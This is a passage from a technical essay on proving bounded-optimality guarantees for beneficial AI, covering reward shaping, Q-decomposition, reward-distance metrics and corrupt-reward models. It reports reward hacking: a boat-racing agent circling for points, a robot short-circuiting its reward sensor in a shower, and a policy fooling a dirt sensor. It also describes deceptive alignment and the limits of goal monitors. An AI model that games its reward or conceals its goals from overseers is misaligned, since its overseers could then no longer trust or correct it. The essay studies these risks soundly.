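Exact bounded optimality depends on small details of the hardware, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if there is a constant k such that, in all sufficiently complex environments, its worst-case value on a machine k times faster is at least as high as any other program's on the original machine. The constant can multiply memory instead of speed. Similarly, computer scientists usually ignore constant factors when comparing algorithms.

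The looser standard makes it possible to build a program without knowing the deadlines. This universal program runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. On a machine four times faster, it always does at least as well as any program on the original machine. For example, if the deadline falls between 4 and 8 seconds, the faster machine finishes everything up to the 8-second program in (1 + 2 + 4 + 8)/4 = 3.75 seconds, so it has an answer at least as good as any the slower machine could produce by the deadline.

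With the three rules above, the universal program runs r₁, r₁ again, and then r₃. On the faster machine it is worth 0.55, more than the 0.25 of the best sequence on the original machine. On the original machine it would finish r₃ only after 11 seconds, which is always too late, so it is worth 0.16. A program can be asymptotically bounded-optimal and still lose more than a third of the value available on its own hardware. Russell's sentence in *Human Compatible* is about machines with the same capabilities, so proving the asymptotic property would not be enough.

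### Finding the best program

So far the designer knows every rule's quality. Russell and Subramanian also prove a result for learned rules, and it has nearly the form of the proposed theorem. For each running time, a learning algorithm finds a rule whose quality is within ε of the best rule of that length, with probability 1 − δ. It also estimates the quality of each rule to within ε_q, with probability 1 − δ_q. The table method then builds a sequence from these estimates. The value of the resulting program satisfies

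V(l_opt) − V(l) ≤ ε + 2ε_q

with probability greater than 1 − m(δ + δ_q), where m is the number of rules in the best program.

The bound includes ε because every rule may be slightly worse than the best rule of its length, and 2ε_q because the method's estimates may be too high for the sequence it picks and too low for the one it should have picked. With ε = 0.05 and ε_q = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.07. The proof also requires accurate estimates for every rule the method might pick, so it is safer to count all the learned rules in m, not just those in the best program.

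The learning algorithm in this theorem runs outside the agent, using separate computing time. It trains on episodes from a fixed distribution and then outputs a finished program. Russell and Subramanian leave open what happens when the agent has to learn on its own hardware while it works. They expect that a small machine might have no stable best configuration and would need to keep rewriting its program.

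The gap also depends on the set **E**. Suppose half of all residents like the windows open at night and half like them closed. The best program for one particular house has the resident's preference built in and achieves a value of 90. A program that has to serve both kinds of resident can ask, but the annoyance lowers the value by 2 points, to 88. A robot that asks has a gap of 2 if the comparator is the first program and 0 if it is the second. The regret bounds for UCRL2 use the first kind of comparator, since the best policy in the MDP already fits the actual house. A theorem about bounded optimality has to state which houses the comparator must be able to serve.

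### Why the unrestricted optimum is out of reach

When the robot can observe the full state, it can compute the best policy in time polynomial in the number of states. This is no longer true when part of the state is hidden, which makes the problem a partially observable MDP (POMDP).

Suppose one of 200 possible guests will visit tonight, each equally likely, and the robot must set 50 switches before it knows which. Each guest has three wishes about three different switches, such as heating on, music off or the porch light on, and is content if at least one comes true. If the robot knew who was coming, it would need to set only one switch correctly. Otherwise, it has to look for a setting that satisfies as many guests as possible. Deciding whether some setting satisfies all of them is the problem 3-SAT, which has no polynomial-time solution unless P = NP. Most computer scientists doubt that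 P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

Here we can compare the robot with an approximation guarantee instead of the optimum. If the robot sets every switch by tossing a coin, each guest is disappointed with probability (1/2)³, so on average 7/8 of the guests are content. Johan Håstad proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fraction larger than this by any fixed margin, even when a perfect setting exists. So if P ≠ NP, no practical machine can behave near-optimally on every such problem. A guarantee of 7/8 of the optimum is achievable, but it might leave 25 guests unhappy even when a setting exists that would satisfy everyone.

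Problems in which the robot observes something after each action are harder still. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best plan over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed in 1999 that when the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some plan's success probability exceeds a given threshold. A resident's preferences are also a hidden part of the state, so a robot that has to learn them while it works faces a problem of this kind.

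Discounting helps a little. With a discount factor of 0.99, everything after step 349 is worth less than 3 points out of 100, so a robot that plans only that far loses less than 3 points. But with just two possible observations per step, a complete plan still has to cover more than 10¹⁰⁴ histories.

All these results concern methods that have to work on every problem of a given type. For one fixed guest list, a very short program can store the best switch settings and output them without computing them. Bounded optimality over that single evening is therefore as demanding as unrestricted optimality, and whoever has to find the program must solve the hard problem. If **E** contains many guest lists and the machine sees the list only at run time, the comparator also has to compute the settings, and its value falls to a level that a real machine can reach.

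### The cost of reaching agreement

Information from people is also limited. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) studies how much a group of people and machines must communicate before they agree on how well things are going.

The model has N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives. Each objective j is a function f_j that scores each of D possible states between 0 and 1. Each agent starts with some private information and its own beliefs about which state is the true one. The agents take turns announcing the scores they expect, and each updates its beliefs based on what it hears. They agree if, for every objective and every pair of agents, the two expected scores differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ.

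Nayebi proves that in the worst case any method of communication needs at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, even if every agent reasons perfectly and has unlimited computing power. If the agents first align their starting beliefs and each bit can shift the likelihoods by only a limited factor, the lower bound rises to the order of MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits, where ν measures how far apart the starting beliefs are.

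Nayebi gives an algorithm for the upper bound. As long as two agents disagree, some agent hears a surprising message within about N messages and can rule out some states that it previously couldn't tell apart from the true one. Each agent can refine its knowledge at most D − 1 times, so after on the order of N²D messages per objective, the beliefs are compatible with a common starting point. From then on, each expected score moves like a random walk between 0 and 1, which limits how long the disagreement can last. In total, the agents need on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. The same bound holds if they announce only "high", "medium" or "low".

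The following figures are for a house with thirty objects (D = 2³⁰), two residents and a robot, ten objectives, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and ν = 0.2. The unknown constants are set to 1 and logarithms are to base 2, so the figures indicate only the scale.

| Bound | Size |
|---|---|
| Minimum for any method | 600 bits |
| Minimum for methods that align starting beliefs gradually | 1.9 × 10¹⁰ bits |
| Sufficient for Nayebi's algorithm | 8.8 × 10¹² messages |

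At one bit per second, 600 bits take ten minutes and 1.9 × 10¹⁰ bits take about 600 years. The general lower bound is therefore no obstacle for a household with ten objectives. It becomes an obstacle if every state needs its own objective, because M is then 2³⁰ and the minimum rises to about 2,000 years. Adding people also increases the time needed, because the communication required grows with the number of pairs. With the same ten objectives, the minimum is 77 days of each person's time for a city of 100,000 and about 17,000 years each for eight billion people. Berdoz and Wattenhofer avoid this by asking only a sample of citizens, but the people outside the sample have then not agreed to anything.

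Nayebi concludes that trying to encode all human values is intractable and that designers should choose a small set of objectives, a recommendation repeated in the slides of a June 2026 talk on the same work. The lower bounds support this only for the worst case, since each proof needs just one set of objectives and beliefs that is hard to reconcile. People who share a culture and a household may start much closer together. The model also gives all agents the same scoring functions, so they can disagree about the state of the house but not about how to score a given state. The modeller therefore needs two objectives to represent one resident who likes music and another who likes quiet. Everyone may then come to agree on how well the robot serves each resident without agreeing on whose wishes should take priority.

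The figures are far larger for agents with limited computing power, who estimate one another's expectations by sampling. For two agents with the same starting beliefs, one objective and very loose tolerances of 1/2, Nayebi's upper bound on the number of operations needed to reach agreement has about 19 trillion digits. This is only an upper bound, so agreement may take fewer operations.

A separate lower bound shows that sampling methods need on the order of 1/ν samples when two agents' beliefs differ only by a probability ν on rare states. Nayebi makes ν as small as e^(−D), so the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of states, and concludes that "reward hacking is globally inevitable". The proof does not support so broad a conclusion, because a difference of e^(−D) in the starting beliefs changes an expected score between 0 and 1 by at most e^(−D), far below any practical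 ε. Missing a rare state matters if the state is a catastrophe that needs its own objective, or if the machine can steer towards it. Nayebi's practical advice, to concentrate oversight on the states where errors would do the most harm, fits this narrower conclusion.

### A small gap to a poor comparator

A machine can be as good as its hardware allows and still be bad for people, as the mail sorter shows. A bound on the gap therefore has to come with some information about how good the comparator is for people.

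Any machine that can run the best program can also run one that does nothing, so the best program is worth at least as much as the idle one. Suppose the value is 50 when the robot is idle and the resident does the cleaning. A robot within 3 points of the best program then has a value of at least 47, whatever its processor. So the objection is right that a small gap doesn't make a machine good, but a small gap does rule out a machine that is much worse than no machine, at least on average.

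This floor disappears if the comparator is the best policy in a class without an idle policy. If every policy in the class runs the vacuum cleaner at night, even the best might be worth 30. The floor also disappears if the designers define value by the wrong reward. With the true reward, a faster processor can't lower the comparator's value, because it can still run the old program at the old speed. If V measures the dirt sensor's score instead, the best program on the faster processor may just be better at fooling the sensor.

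Agreement between people and machines has a similar limitation. A robot and a resident who are both confident that a new cleaning product is harmless agree completely, even if it is toxic.

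## Machines built from several learning components

The bounds so far cover a single learner with a single reward, but Russell's machine has three learners, each with its own reward. Proving such a bound for every component doesn't prove one for the whole machine, because the reward one component can earn depends on what the others do.

### Adding up the components' values

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes a design in which components that learn separately can produce good behaviour overall. The machine's total reward is a sum, and each component learns from its own share. In the household robot, a laundry component might earn reward for dry washing and a garden component for healthy plants. In each state, every component reports a Q-value for each action, which estimates how much of its own reward will follow if the robot takes that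 action now. An arbiter adds up the Q-values for each action and picks the action with the highest total. Because the arbiter receives Q-values and not just each component's recommended action, it can choose a compromise that no component ranks first.

A Q-value depends on what the robot does after the action, and two standard learning algorithms treat this differently. After each step, both move the old Q-value towards a target. For component j, with reward rⱼ, next state s′ and discount γ, the targets are

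Q-learning: rⱼ + γ × (the highest Qⱼ(s′, a) over all actions a)

Sarsa: rⱼ + γ × Qⱼ(s′, a′), where a′ is the arbiter's choice in s′

Q-learning values the next state as if component j will control the robot from then on, whereas Sarsa values it under the policy the robot actually follows.

Suppose it is about to rain. If the robot goes outside, it has time to bring in the washing or to cover the seedlings, but not both, and either job earns 1 for the component concerned. If it stays inside, it can do a smaller job for each component, worth 0.7 apiece. Once outside, the arbiter always chooses the washing. Without discounting, the components report these values:

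| Action and algorithm | Laundry | Garden | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go outside, Q-learning | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Go outside, Sarsa | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stay inside, either algorithm | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

The robot goes outside with Q-learning but stays inside with Sarsa. Going outside earns it 1, when it could have earned 1.4. More training won't help Q-learning, because each component already reports exactly what it could earn if it were in charge.

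Russell and Zimdars state the general result that the machine reaches a globally optimal policy if every component uses Sarsa, while local Q-learning leads to suboptimal behaviour. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives a short proof of why Sarsa works. The Sarsa targets add up to the total reward plus γ times the summed Q-value of the arbiter's choice. Since the arbiter picks the action with the highest sum, a single Q-learner trained on the total reward would use the same target. With Q-learning, the summed Q-value is replaced by the sum of each component's own maximum, which is at least as large as the maximum of the sum and is larger whenever no single action is best for every component.

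The overestimate can stop the robot from doing anything. Laroche and colleagues describe a state in which one component's job is to the left, another's is to the right, and finishing either ends the episode. If each job is worth 1 and the discount is 0.99, the components' values sum to 1 for going left or right. For waiting, they sum to 0.99 × (1 + 1) = 1.98, because each component calculates its value as if the robot will do that component's job next. The robot therefore waits forever and gets no reward. Laroche and colleagues call such states attractors, and prove that none exist if no action is ever worse for any component than losing one turn. Scheduling problems can meet this condition, but navigation problems generally can't, since a step towards one goal is often a step away from another.

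The proof for Sarsa requires every component to see the full state, which removes much of the benefit of splitting up the problem. Laroche and colleagues tested their methods on Pac-Boy, a simplified version of the video game Ms. Pac-Man, whose maze has 76 positions for the player and 75 for fruit. These alone allow about 3 × 10²⁴ states, whereas a component responsible for one fruit could ignore the other 74. But the arbiter's choices depend on all the fruit, so it may act differently in situations that look the same to that component. The component's view is therefore no longer Markov under the arbiter's policy, and convergence isn't guaranteed. Local Q-learning converges if the component's own view is Markov for any given action, but it may converge to the wrong values. In the experiments, local Q-learning became very unstable when the researchers added noise, while the version that evaluated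 the arbiter's policy reached similar scores and was robust to noise.

The whole machine has a finite bound if the components' values are accurate enough. Suppose that component j's estimates are within εⱼ of the correct values for the policy the robot actually follows, in every state and for every action. The sum of the components' estimates is then within ε = ε₁ + ε₂ + … of the correct total. As before, picking the action with the highest estimate loses at most 2ε, but here the robot picks at every step, so the gap is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). For three components each accurate to 0.01, with γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.06/0.01 = 6 on the household robot's scale of 100. Local Q-learning can't meet the condition in the garden example, because the garden component's estimate for going outside stays at 1 when the correct value is 0.

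With this design, the sum of the component rewards can serve as the single feedback reward f in the three-term split. An object recogniser, a planner and an arm controller don't fit it as well, because they don't earn separate shares of the resident's welfare. The recogniser's score may count a mislabelled mug and a mislabelled gas flame as equal errors, though only one of them matters much for planning. A similar problem arises when a planner calls subroutines. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, point out that a subroutine may behave badly if it ignores the value of the state in which it finishes. A cleaning routine might clean the bedroom thoroughly but leave the robot at the far end of the house with a flat battery. Storing the value of every possible finishing state can take a lot of memory, since each value depends on everything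 the robot does afterwards. They instead build these values from Q-functions at higher levels of the program.

### Two learners stuck on the worse option

Separate guarantees can also fail when every component has the correct total reward. Suppose the planner and the arm controller can each use one of two coordinate systems for the kitchen, A or B. If both use A, the robot handles every plate well and each component receives a reward of 1. If both use B, each receives 0.5. If they use different systems, the arm misses the plates and each receives 0.

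If both components use B for a thousand steps, each earns a total reward of 500. Regret in repeated games is usually measured against the best single action, given what the other player actually did. A component that switched to A by itself would have earned 0, so neither has any regret. But each could have earned 1,000 if both had used A, so the machine loses 0.5 on every step. If matching on A gave a reward of 100 instead of 1, both components would still have zero regret on B, and the machine would get one two-hundredth of what it could have earned.

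Exploration may not lead the components to switch from B to A. If each component tries A independently on 1% of steps, its partner also uses A on only 1% of those steps, so A earns 0.01 on average while B earns 0.495. Each component's data therefore correctly show that B is better. A becomes better for a component only when its partner uses A more than a third of the time.

The regret bound for UCRL2 doesn't solve this problem, because it requires a fixed environment and each component's environment includes another learner. Even if the other component settled on B permanently, the bound would compare the learner with the best response to B, which is B. A person and a robot who adapt to each other can get stuck in the same way.

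A single learner that chooses for both components would have four joint actions and could try A with A. This restores the usual guarantee, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of components. Ten components with four actions each have 4¹⁰ joint actions, about a million, and the UCRL2 bound grows with the square root of the number of joint actions. The alternative is to assume some coordination in advance, such as a shared schedule for exploration or a designer who fixes the coordinate system.

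### Extra rewards that leave the gap unchanged

A component's reward can differ greatly from the overall goal and still do no harm. Designers often add rewards for progress, a practice called shaping, because a robot that is rewarded only at the end of a long task may take a very long time to find the reward.

Careless shaping can change what the robot learns. In an example from the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), every step of a journey has a reward of −1, a forward step earns a bonus of 3 and reaching the destination earns 100. One step forward and one step back then earn a net reward of 1, so without discounting, the agent gets the most reward by repeating them forever. The slides also cite a 1998 bicycle simulation by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded their agent for driving towards a goal but didn't punish it for driving away. The agent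 rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the journey above, a backward step now costs an extra 3, so going back and forth earns −2, as it did before shaping.

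The discounted sum of these additions is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

because each later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The value of every policy therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and the gap between any two policies stays exactly the same. This holds even if Φ is a poor guide to progress. In the three-term split, the two reward-error terms are Φ(s₀) and −Φ(s₀), which cancel. If a clean kitchen has a potential of 50 and every other state has 0, the feedback can be wrong by 50 in a single minute. That is a hundred times the error at which the two reward-error bounds in the household example became vacuous, yet the robot loses nothing. Some measures of the distance between two rewards ignore shaping for this reason.

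Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant, can make a suboptimal policy look best in some MDP. Recent systems often make such changes. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies rewards written by language models, which can include penalties for stagnation and other terms that don't have the required form. It doesn't claim that these terms preserve the optimal policy, and warns that repeated bonuses can favour delaying the end of a task.

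The theorem also requires every final state in a finite episode to have a potential of 0, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes. Otherwise, the robot keeps a bonus for stopping in a state with a high potential. The same paper cites a result that invariance still holds when the potential changes over time. *Length Value Model* (2026), which proposes shaping a language model's training with predictions of output length, says that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes along with the policy. These statements are compatible, because the sum still cancels if the amount added on entering a state equals the amount subtracted on leaving it. If an update in between raises the potential from 5 to 8, the robot gains about 5 and loses 8, which penalises any policy that passes through the state.

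Even correct shaping can increase the learning error. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for Q-learning and most common ways of choosing actions, shaping has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the initial Q-values. Initial values that are too low can make the time needed to find a goal exponential in the size of the problem, while optimistic values keep it polynomial in deterministic environments.

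### Internal rewards for limited agents

When an agent can't find the best policy for the real goal, designers sometimes want to give it a reward that makes a different policy look best. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) define an optimal internal reward as the one that makes a given agent score highest on the designer's measure, averaged over a set of environments. This resembles the definition of a bounded-optimal program, except that the designer searches over rewards for a fixed learning algorithm.

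In one experiment, a simulated animal lives in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Success is measured only by the number of steps on which the animal isn't hungry, but it can't eat when it is thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Many did better than any reward based on hunger alone, and all of those included a penalty for thirst. The best penalty was small, at 0.04, because larger ones can keep the animal drinking when it should be eating.

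Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this idea on agents with specific limits. One agent lived in a grid with three corridors and had to eat worms that appeared at the corridors' ends, but it couldn't see a worm until it reached the worm's location. When it was rewarded only for eating, it ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, while a random agent ate one every 167. The best internal reward gave much more weight to actions the agent hadn't tried recently than to eating. With this reward, the agent ate a worm every 13 steps. An agent that could remember where it had looked ate one every 9.

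These internal rewards depend on the agent's limitations. In another experiment, Sorg and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent could plan and chose a new internal reward for each depth. At intermediate depths, the reward sometimes helped as much as two extra steps of planning. Once the agent could plan eight steps ahead, far enough to reach every worm, the benefit disappeared. They conjecture that unlimited agents never need a separate internal reward.

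Russell wants the theorem to hold however smart the components become, and a fixed internal reward of this kind doesn't guarantee that, because a better planner may just get better at collecting novelty. Potential-based shaping doesn't have this weakness, because it keeps the ranking of policies the same for any planner. With designed rewards, the theorem has to assume that someone chooses the reward again after every upgrade and can measure the true value of the resulting behaviour. Sorg and colleagues did this by simulating agents whose success was easy to count. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method with convergence guarantees for adjusting the internal reward while the agent works. The method could track changes in the agent, but it still needs the designer's measure as its target.

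### Objectives that nobody specified

So far, the designer has chosen every reward. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, argue that training could also produce a component with its own objective. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training a neural network is such a search over possible weights. If the trained network is also an optimiser, they call it a mesa-optimiser, and nobody writes down its objective.

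In one example, an agent learns to solve mazes and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door. All the doors in training are red, so an agent that heads for doors and one that heads for red things earn the same reward. Later the doors are blue, and there are red objects that aren't doors. The agent that heads for red things may then navigate competently to one of those objects instead of a door.

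Russell's premise that the components optimise their feedback rewards therefore describes the training algorithm, but the trained network may optimise something else. The split's three terms still cover this case. If the reward for doors is correct, both reward-error terms are zero, and the failure in the new mazes is a learning error. A bound on behaviour in those mazes would cover it, whatever happens inside the network. UCRL2 has such a bound because it keeps learning in the environment where it acts, and its planner uses an objective that the programmers wrote. No comparable bound exists for large neural networks in general.

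There is now good evidence that networks can learn to search. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Its designers gave it no model of the game to plan with. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's internal activity at each square, whether it would later push a box from there and in which direction. The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the network revised routes that turned out to be blocked. Changing these internal plans changed the network's moves, which is much stronger evidence of planning than prediction alone. But the plans were for solving the puzzle, so the experiment supports the argument's claim about learned search, not its claim about a wrong objective.

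Researchers can also find internal representations of goals in language models. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (*Goal Encoding in LLMs*, 2026) gave a coding model prompts that listed several sub-tasks, such as checking for palindromes. They identified 122 attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between positions in a text, whose outputs encode the next sub-task. Three tokens (short pieces of text) before the model began the relevant code, they could decode a correct description more than 90% of the time, as judged by another language model that gave credit for partial matches. When they moved the encoding into a program in another programming language, the model usually carried out the same operation there. Blocking the 122 heads' access to the task left performance largely intact, so a monitor that reads only these heads could miss other routes by which a goal affects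 behaviour. The goals came from the prompt, so the main experiments don't establish how often training creates a goal that nobody intended.

Hubinger and colleagues presented their argument as speculative, and their claim about wrong objectives in very capable systems remains uncertain. A theorem must still rule out such objectives or limit the damage they could do. It could rule out learned search by allowing only simple components, but that conflicts with Russell's requirement that the components can become arbitrarily smart.

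Another way to bound the gap is to assume that training covers every situation the machine will meet. A few examples of each situation are not enough. If 1% of the training doors are blue, an agent that fails at every blue door loses only 0.01 per maze on average during training, but 1 per maze in a building where all the doors are blue. Coverage is also hard to guarantee if a network pursues the training objective only as a means to another goal, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. Such a network could behave well on every training example and change its behaviour when some cue reveals that training is over.

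The proof could instead assume that the internal objective g, which the trained planner optimises, is always within 0.01 per minute of the feedback reward f. If f is also always within 0.01 of the true reward, then g is within 0.02 of the true reward, and the reward errors add at most 4 to the household robot's gap instead of 2. This limit holds however capable the planner is, but only if the assumption is true in every state, including states that never came up in training. Sen Sharma and colleagues can decode a short description of a model's next sub-task, whereas this proof needs the numerical value of g to within 0.01 everywhere.

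## What errors in the reward feedback cost

If the feedback reward is within 0.01 of the true reward in every state, the reward-error terms stay small. But this condition is stricter than necessary, because potential-based shaping can make the two rewards differ by far more than 0.01 without harming the resident. A bound for realistic feedback needs a measure of reward error that reflects how much harm the error does.

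### Measuring the distance between two rewards

The obvious measure is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared errors for every state and action. Suppose the robot chooses every minute between washing up, vacuuming and waiting, and its choice never changes the state of the house. The true rewards are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The table compares them with three feedback rewards. The last column shows the largest possible loss in true value when the robot switches to a policy that earns at least as much feedback as its current one. The loss is given as a share of the difference in true value between the best and worst policies.

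| Feedback for washing up, vacuuming, waiting | Ordinary distance from the true reward | STARC distance | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 5, 1 | 9.3 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.9, 1.0, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 56% |
| 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.58 | 2 | 100% |

The feedback in the top row is ten times the true reward, so it is far from the true reward but ranks every policy correctly. The feedback in the bottom row is close to the true reward but ranks the policies in reverse, and a robot that maximises it waits all day. The feedback in the middle row overrates vacuuming. It gives 0.9 per minute for washing up all the time, and the same for vacuuming eight minutes out of every nine and waiting for the ninth. The true reward is 0.9 per minute for washing up but 0.46 for vacuuming and waiting.

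Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that avoid both problems. The name stands for "standardised reward comparison", and the calculation has three steps:

1. Remove from each reward everything that has no effect on how it ranks policies.
2. Divide each result by its size, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

The first step removes potential-based shaping and any shift of reward between an action's possible outcomes that leaves the action's average reward the same. For example, if 10% of plates break, a reward of 1 for each plate that survives is equivalent to a reward of 0.9 for every plate washed. Two of the co-authors had already proved that only these two changes and multiplication by a positive number preserve the ranking of all policies.

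One way to carry out the first step is to replace the reward for an action in state s with

average reward for the action − V(s) + γ × average V(next state)

where V is the value of a state under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. In the table's example, this subtracts the average of the three rewards. The true reward becomes (0.4, 0, −0.4), and dividing by its length gives (0.71, 0, −0.71). The top row ends up at the same point. The bottom row ends up at the opposite point, at a distance of 2, which is the maximum for this version of the metric.

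### Bounds in both directions

For every STARC distance d there are positive constants L and U such that, for any true reward r and feedback reward f,

L × W × d(r, f) ≤ largest loss ≤ U × W × d(r, f)

where W is the difference in true value between the best and worst policies, and the largest loss is the quantity in the table before dividing by W. Skalse and colleagues call it worst-case regret, although it compares two fixed policies and doesn't add up over a period of learning. The constants depend on the environment and on the metric. In the table's example, U must be at least 0.90 because of the middle row, and L can be at most 0.5 because of the bottom row.

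To prove the upper bound, Skalse and colleagues take the calculation that limited the household robot's gap to 2, apply it to the standardised rewards and then undo the standardisation.

The lower bound comes from a geometric argument. A policy's discounted visit counts record how often it makes each move from one state to another. Its value is the sum of these counts weighted by the rewards, so each reward defines a direction in which value rises fastest. If r and f define different directions, some pair of policies has the same value under f but different values under r. The wider the angle between the directions, the more the robot can lose by switching between such policies.

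The upper bound guarantees that a reward is safe to optimise when the distance is small. When the distance is large, the lower bound guarantees that some switch between policies that the feedback rewards or leaves neutral causes a large loss. Skalse and colleagues also prove that any other distance with both kinds of bound agrees with theirs up to constant factors.

If the learned policy earns at least as much feedback as the best policy π\*, which is always true of an exact optimiser, the theorem implies that the gap is at most U × W × d(r, f). A proof that a method of learning rewards gets within distance d of the true reward with probability 1 − δ would therefore give a bound on value to humans. The theorem requires finitely many states and actions, and it shows that U exists without giving a number for it. Calculating the distance also requires the true reward, so STARC metrics are useful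 in proofs and in tests where the researchers chose the true reward themselves, but they can't certify the reward of a robot in someone's home. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses them to study rewards that an algorithm infers from a person's behaviour with an inaccurate model of that person.

### How STARC differs from EPIC

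EPIC, an earlier metric that Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020, also standardises rewards before comparing them. It removes shaping and scale but does not use the probabilities of an action's outcomes. One can therefore compare two rewards without knowing where the robot will work, and EPIC has an upper bound on regret that holds in every environment.

But that bound is relative to the size of the numbers in the reward function, and Skalse and colleagues argue that it should be relative to W, the amount of value actually at stake. Suppose two feedback rewards both give 1 for each plate that survives washing and subtract 9 for each one that breaks. If 10% of plates break, these rewards and penalties average zero, so they don't affect which policy is best. One feedback reward also gives a tiny bonus for cleaning, and the other an equally tiny penalty. The two rank policies in opposite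 orders, yet EPIC puts them very close together because the large numbers for plates are identical. Skalse and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that EPIC gives no upper bound relative to W in any environment.

The EPIC distance doesn't give a lower bound on the gap either. Suppose one reward function gives 1 if the robot vacuums the kitchen and stays there, and 0.1 if it vacuums the kitchen and ends up in the hall, while a second swaps the two amounts. Under both, the best policy is to vacuum the kitchen as often as possible. Both also rank all policies identically wherever the robot works, but the EPIC distance between them is greater than zero.

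In practice the difference is smaller than these examples suggest. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random MDPs with 32 states and 4 actions, and measured how closely each metric tracked the regret from optimising the wrong reward. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the STARC metric most like it. The choice of norm, the formula for the size of a reward, also mattered. A different norm raised the STARC correlation to 0.873, and one unsuitable pair of norms reduced EPIC's to 0.052.

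A second experiment used a simulated robot arm with a continuous range of positions, where the metric has to be estimated from samples. The estimated distance between a reward and a shaped version of itself was 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimated distance was 1.38 to a completely random reward and 1.71 to the reward's exact negative. The estimates are in the right order, so they could help a designer choose between candidate rewards, but they are far too inaccurate to use in a bound.

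### A world and its mirror image

Feedback can also be right in almost every state and badly wrong in a few. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum. In another example the paper cites, an agent trained on a boat-racing game circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. It lost every race but scored about 20% more than a winning strategy.

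Their model, the corrupt-reward MDP, adds a corruption function to an ordinary MDP. This function turns the true reward in each state into the reward the agent observes. In the shower, it returns 1 whatever the true reward is. In a room with a working sensor, it returns the true reward. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that the two rewards never differ by more than some small amount, but rejected this assumption because all of their examples violate it.

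If every corruption function is possible, no agent can have a good guarantee. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image that has the same rooms and in which actions have the same effects. A state worth r in the original is worth 1 − r in the mirror, and the corruption changes so that every sensor reading stays the same. A shower that is worth 0 but reads 1 is worth 1 in the mirror, where the reading of 1 is correct. A kitchen that is worth 0.8 and reads 0.8 is worth 0.2 in the mirror but still reads 0.8. The robot observes the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way.

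Suppose that over t minutes the robot can expect to collect a total true reward of G in the original world. In the mirror world it then collects t − G. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could collect in the original. The highest total in the mirror world is t − m, which belongs to the policy that does worst in the original. The robot's regret is therefore

- M − G in the original world, and
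- (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world.

Whatever the robot does, its regrets in the original world and the mirror world add up to M − m, the gap between the highest and lowest possible totals. At least one of the two regrets is therefore (M − m)/2 or more. The largest value of M − m across the worlds is the greatest regret that any policy can suffer in any of them, so every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that maximum. For example, if totals over 100 minutes can range from 10 to 90 and the robot collects 70, its regret is 20 in the original world and 60 in the mirror world.

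The proof doesn't depend on the agent's intelligence or computing power, so smarter components can't avoid its conclusion. But it describes the worst case, and it treats a house where every reading means its opposite as no less possible than a normal one. The proof implies that the "few more conditions" in a theorem like Russell's must include some assumption about how the feedback relates to the true reward.

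### Why treating the reward as evidence isn't enough

Everitt and colleagues next assume that the designers have made some states safe from corruption and that at most q of the remaining states are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, where the agent can get from any state to any other and remain in any state, and where good states are common.

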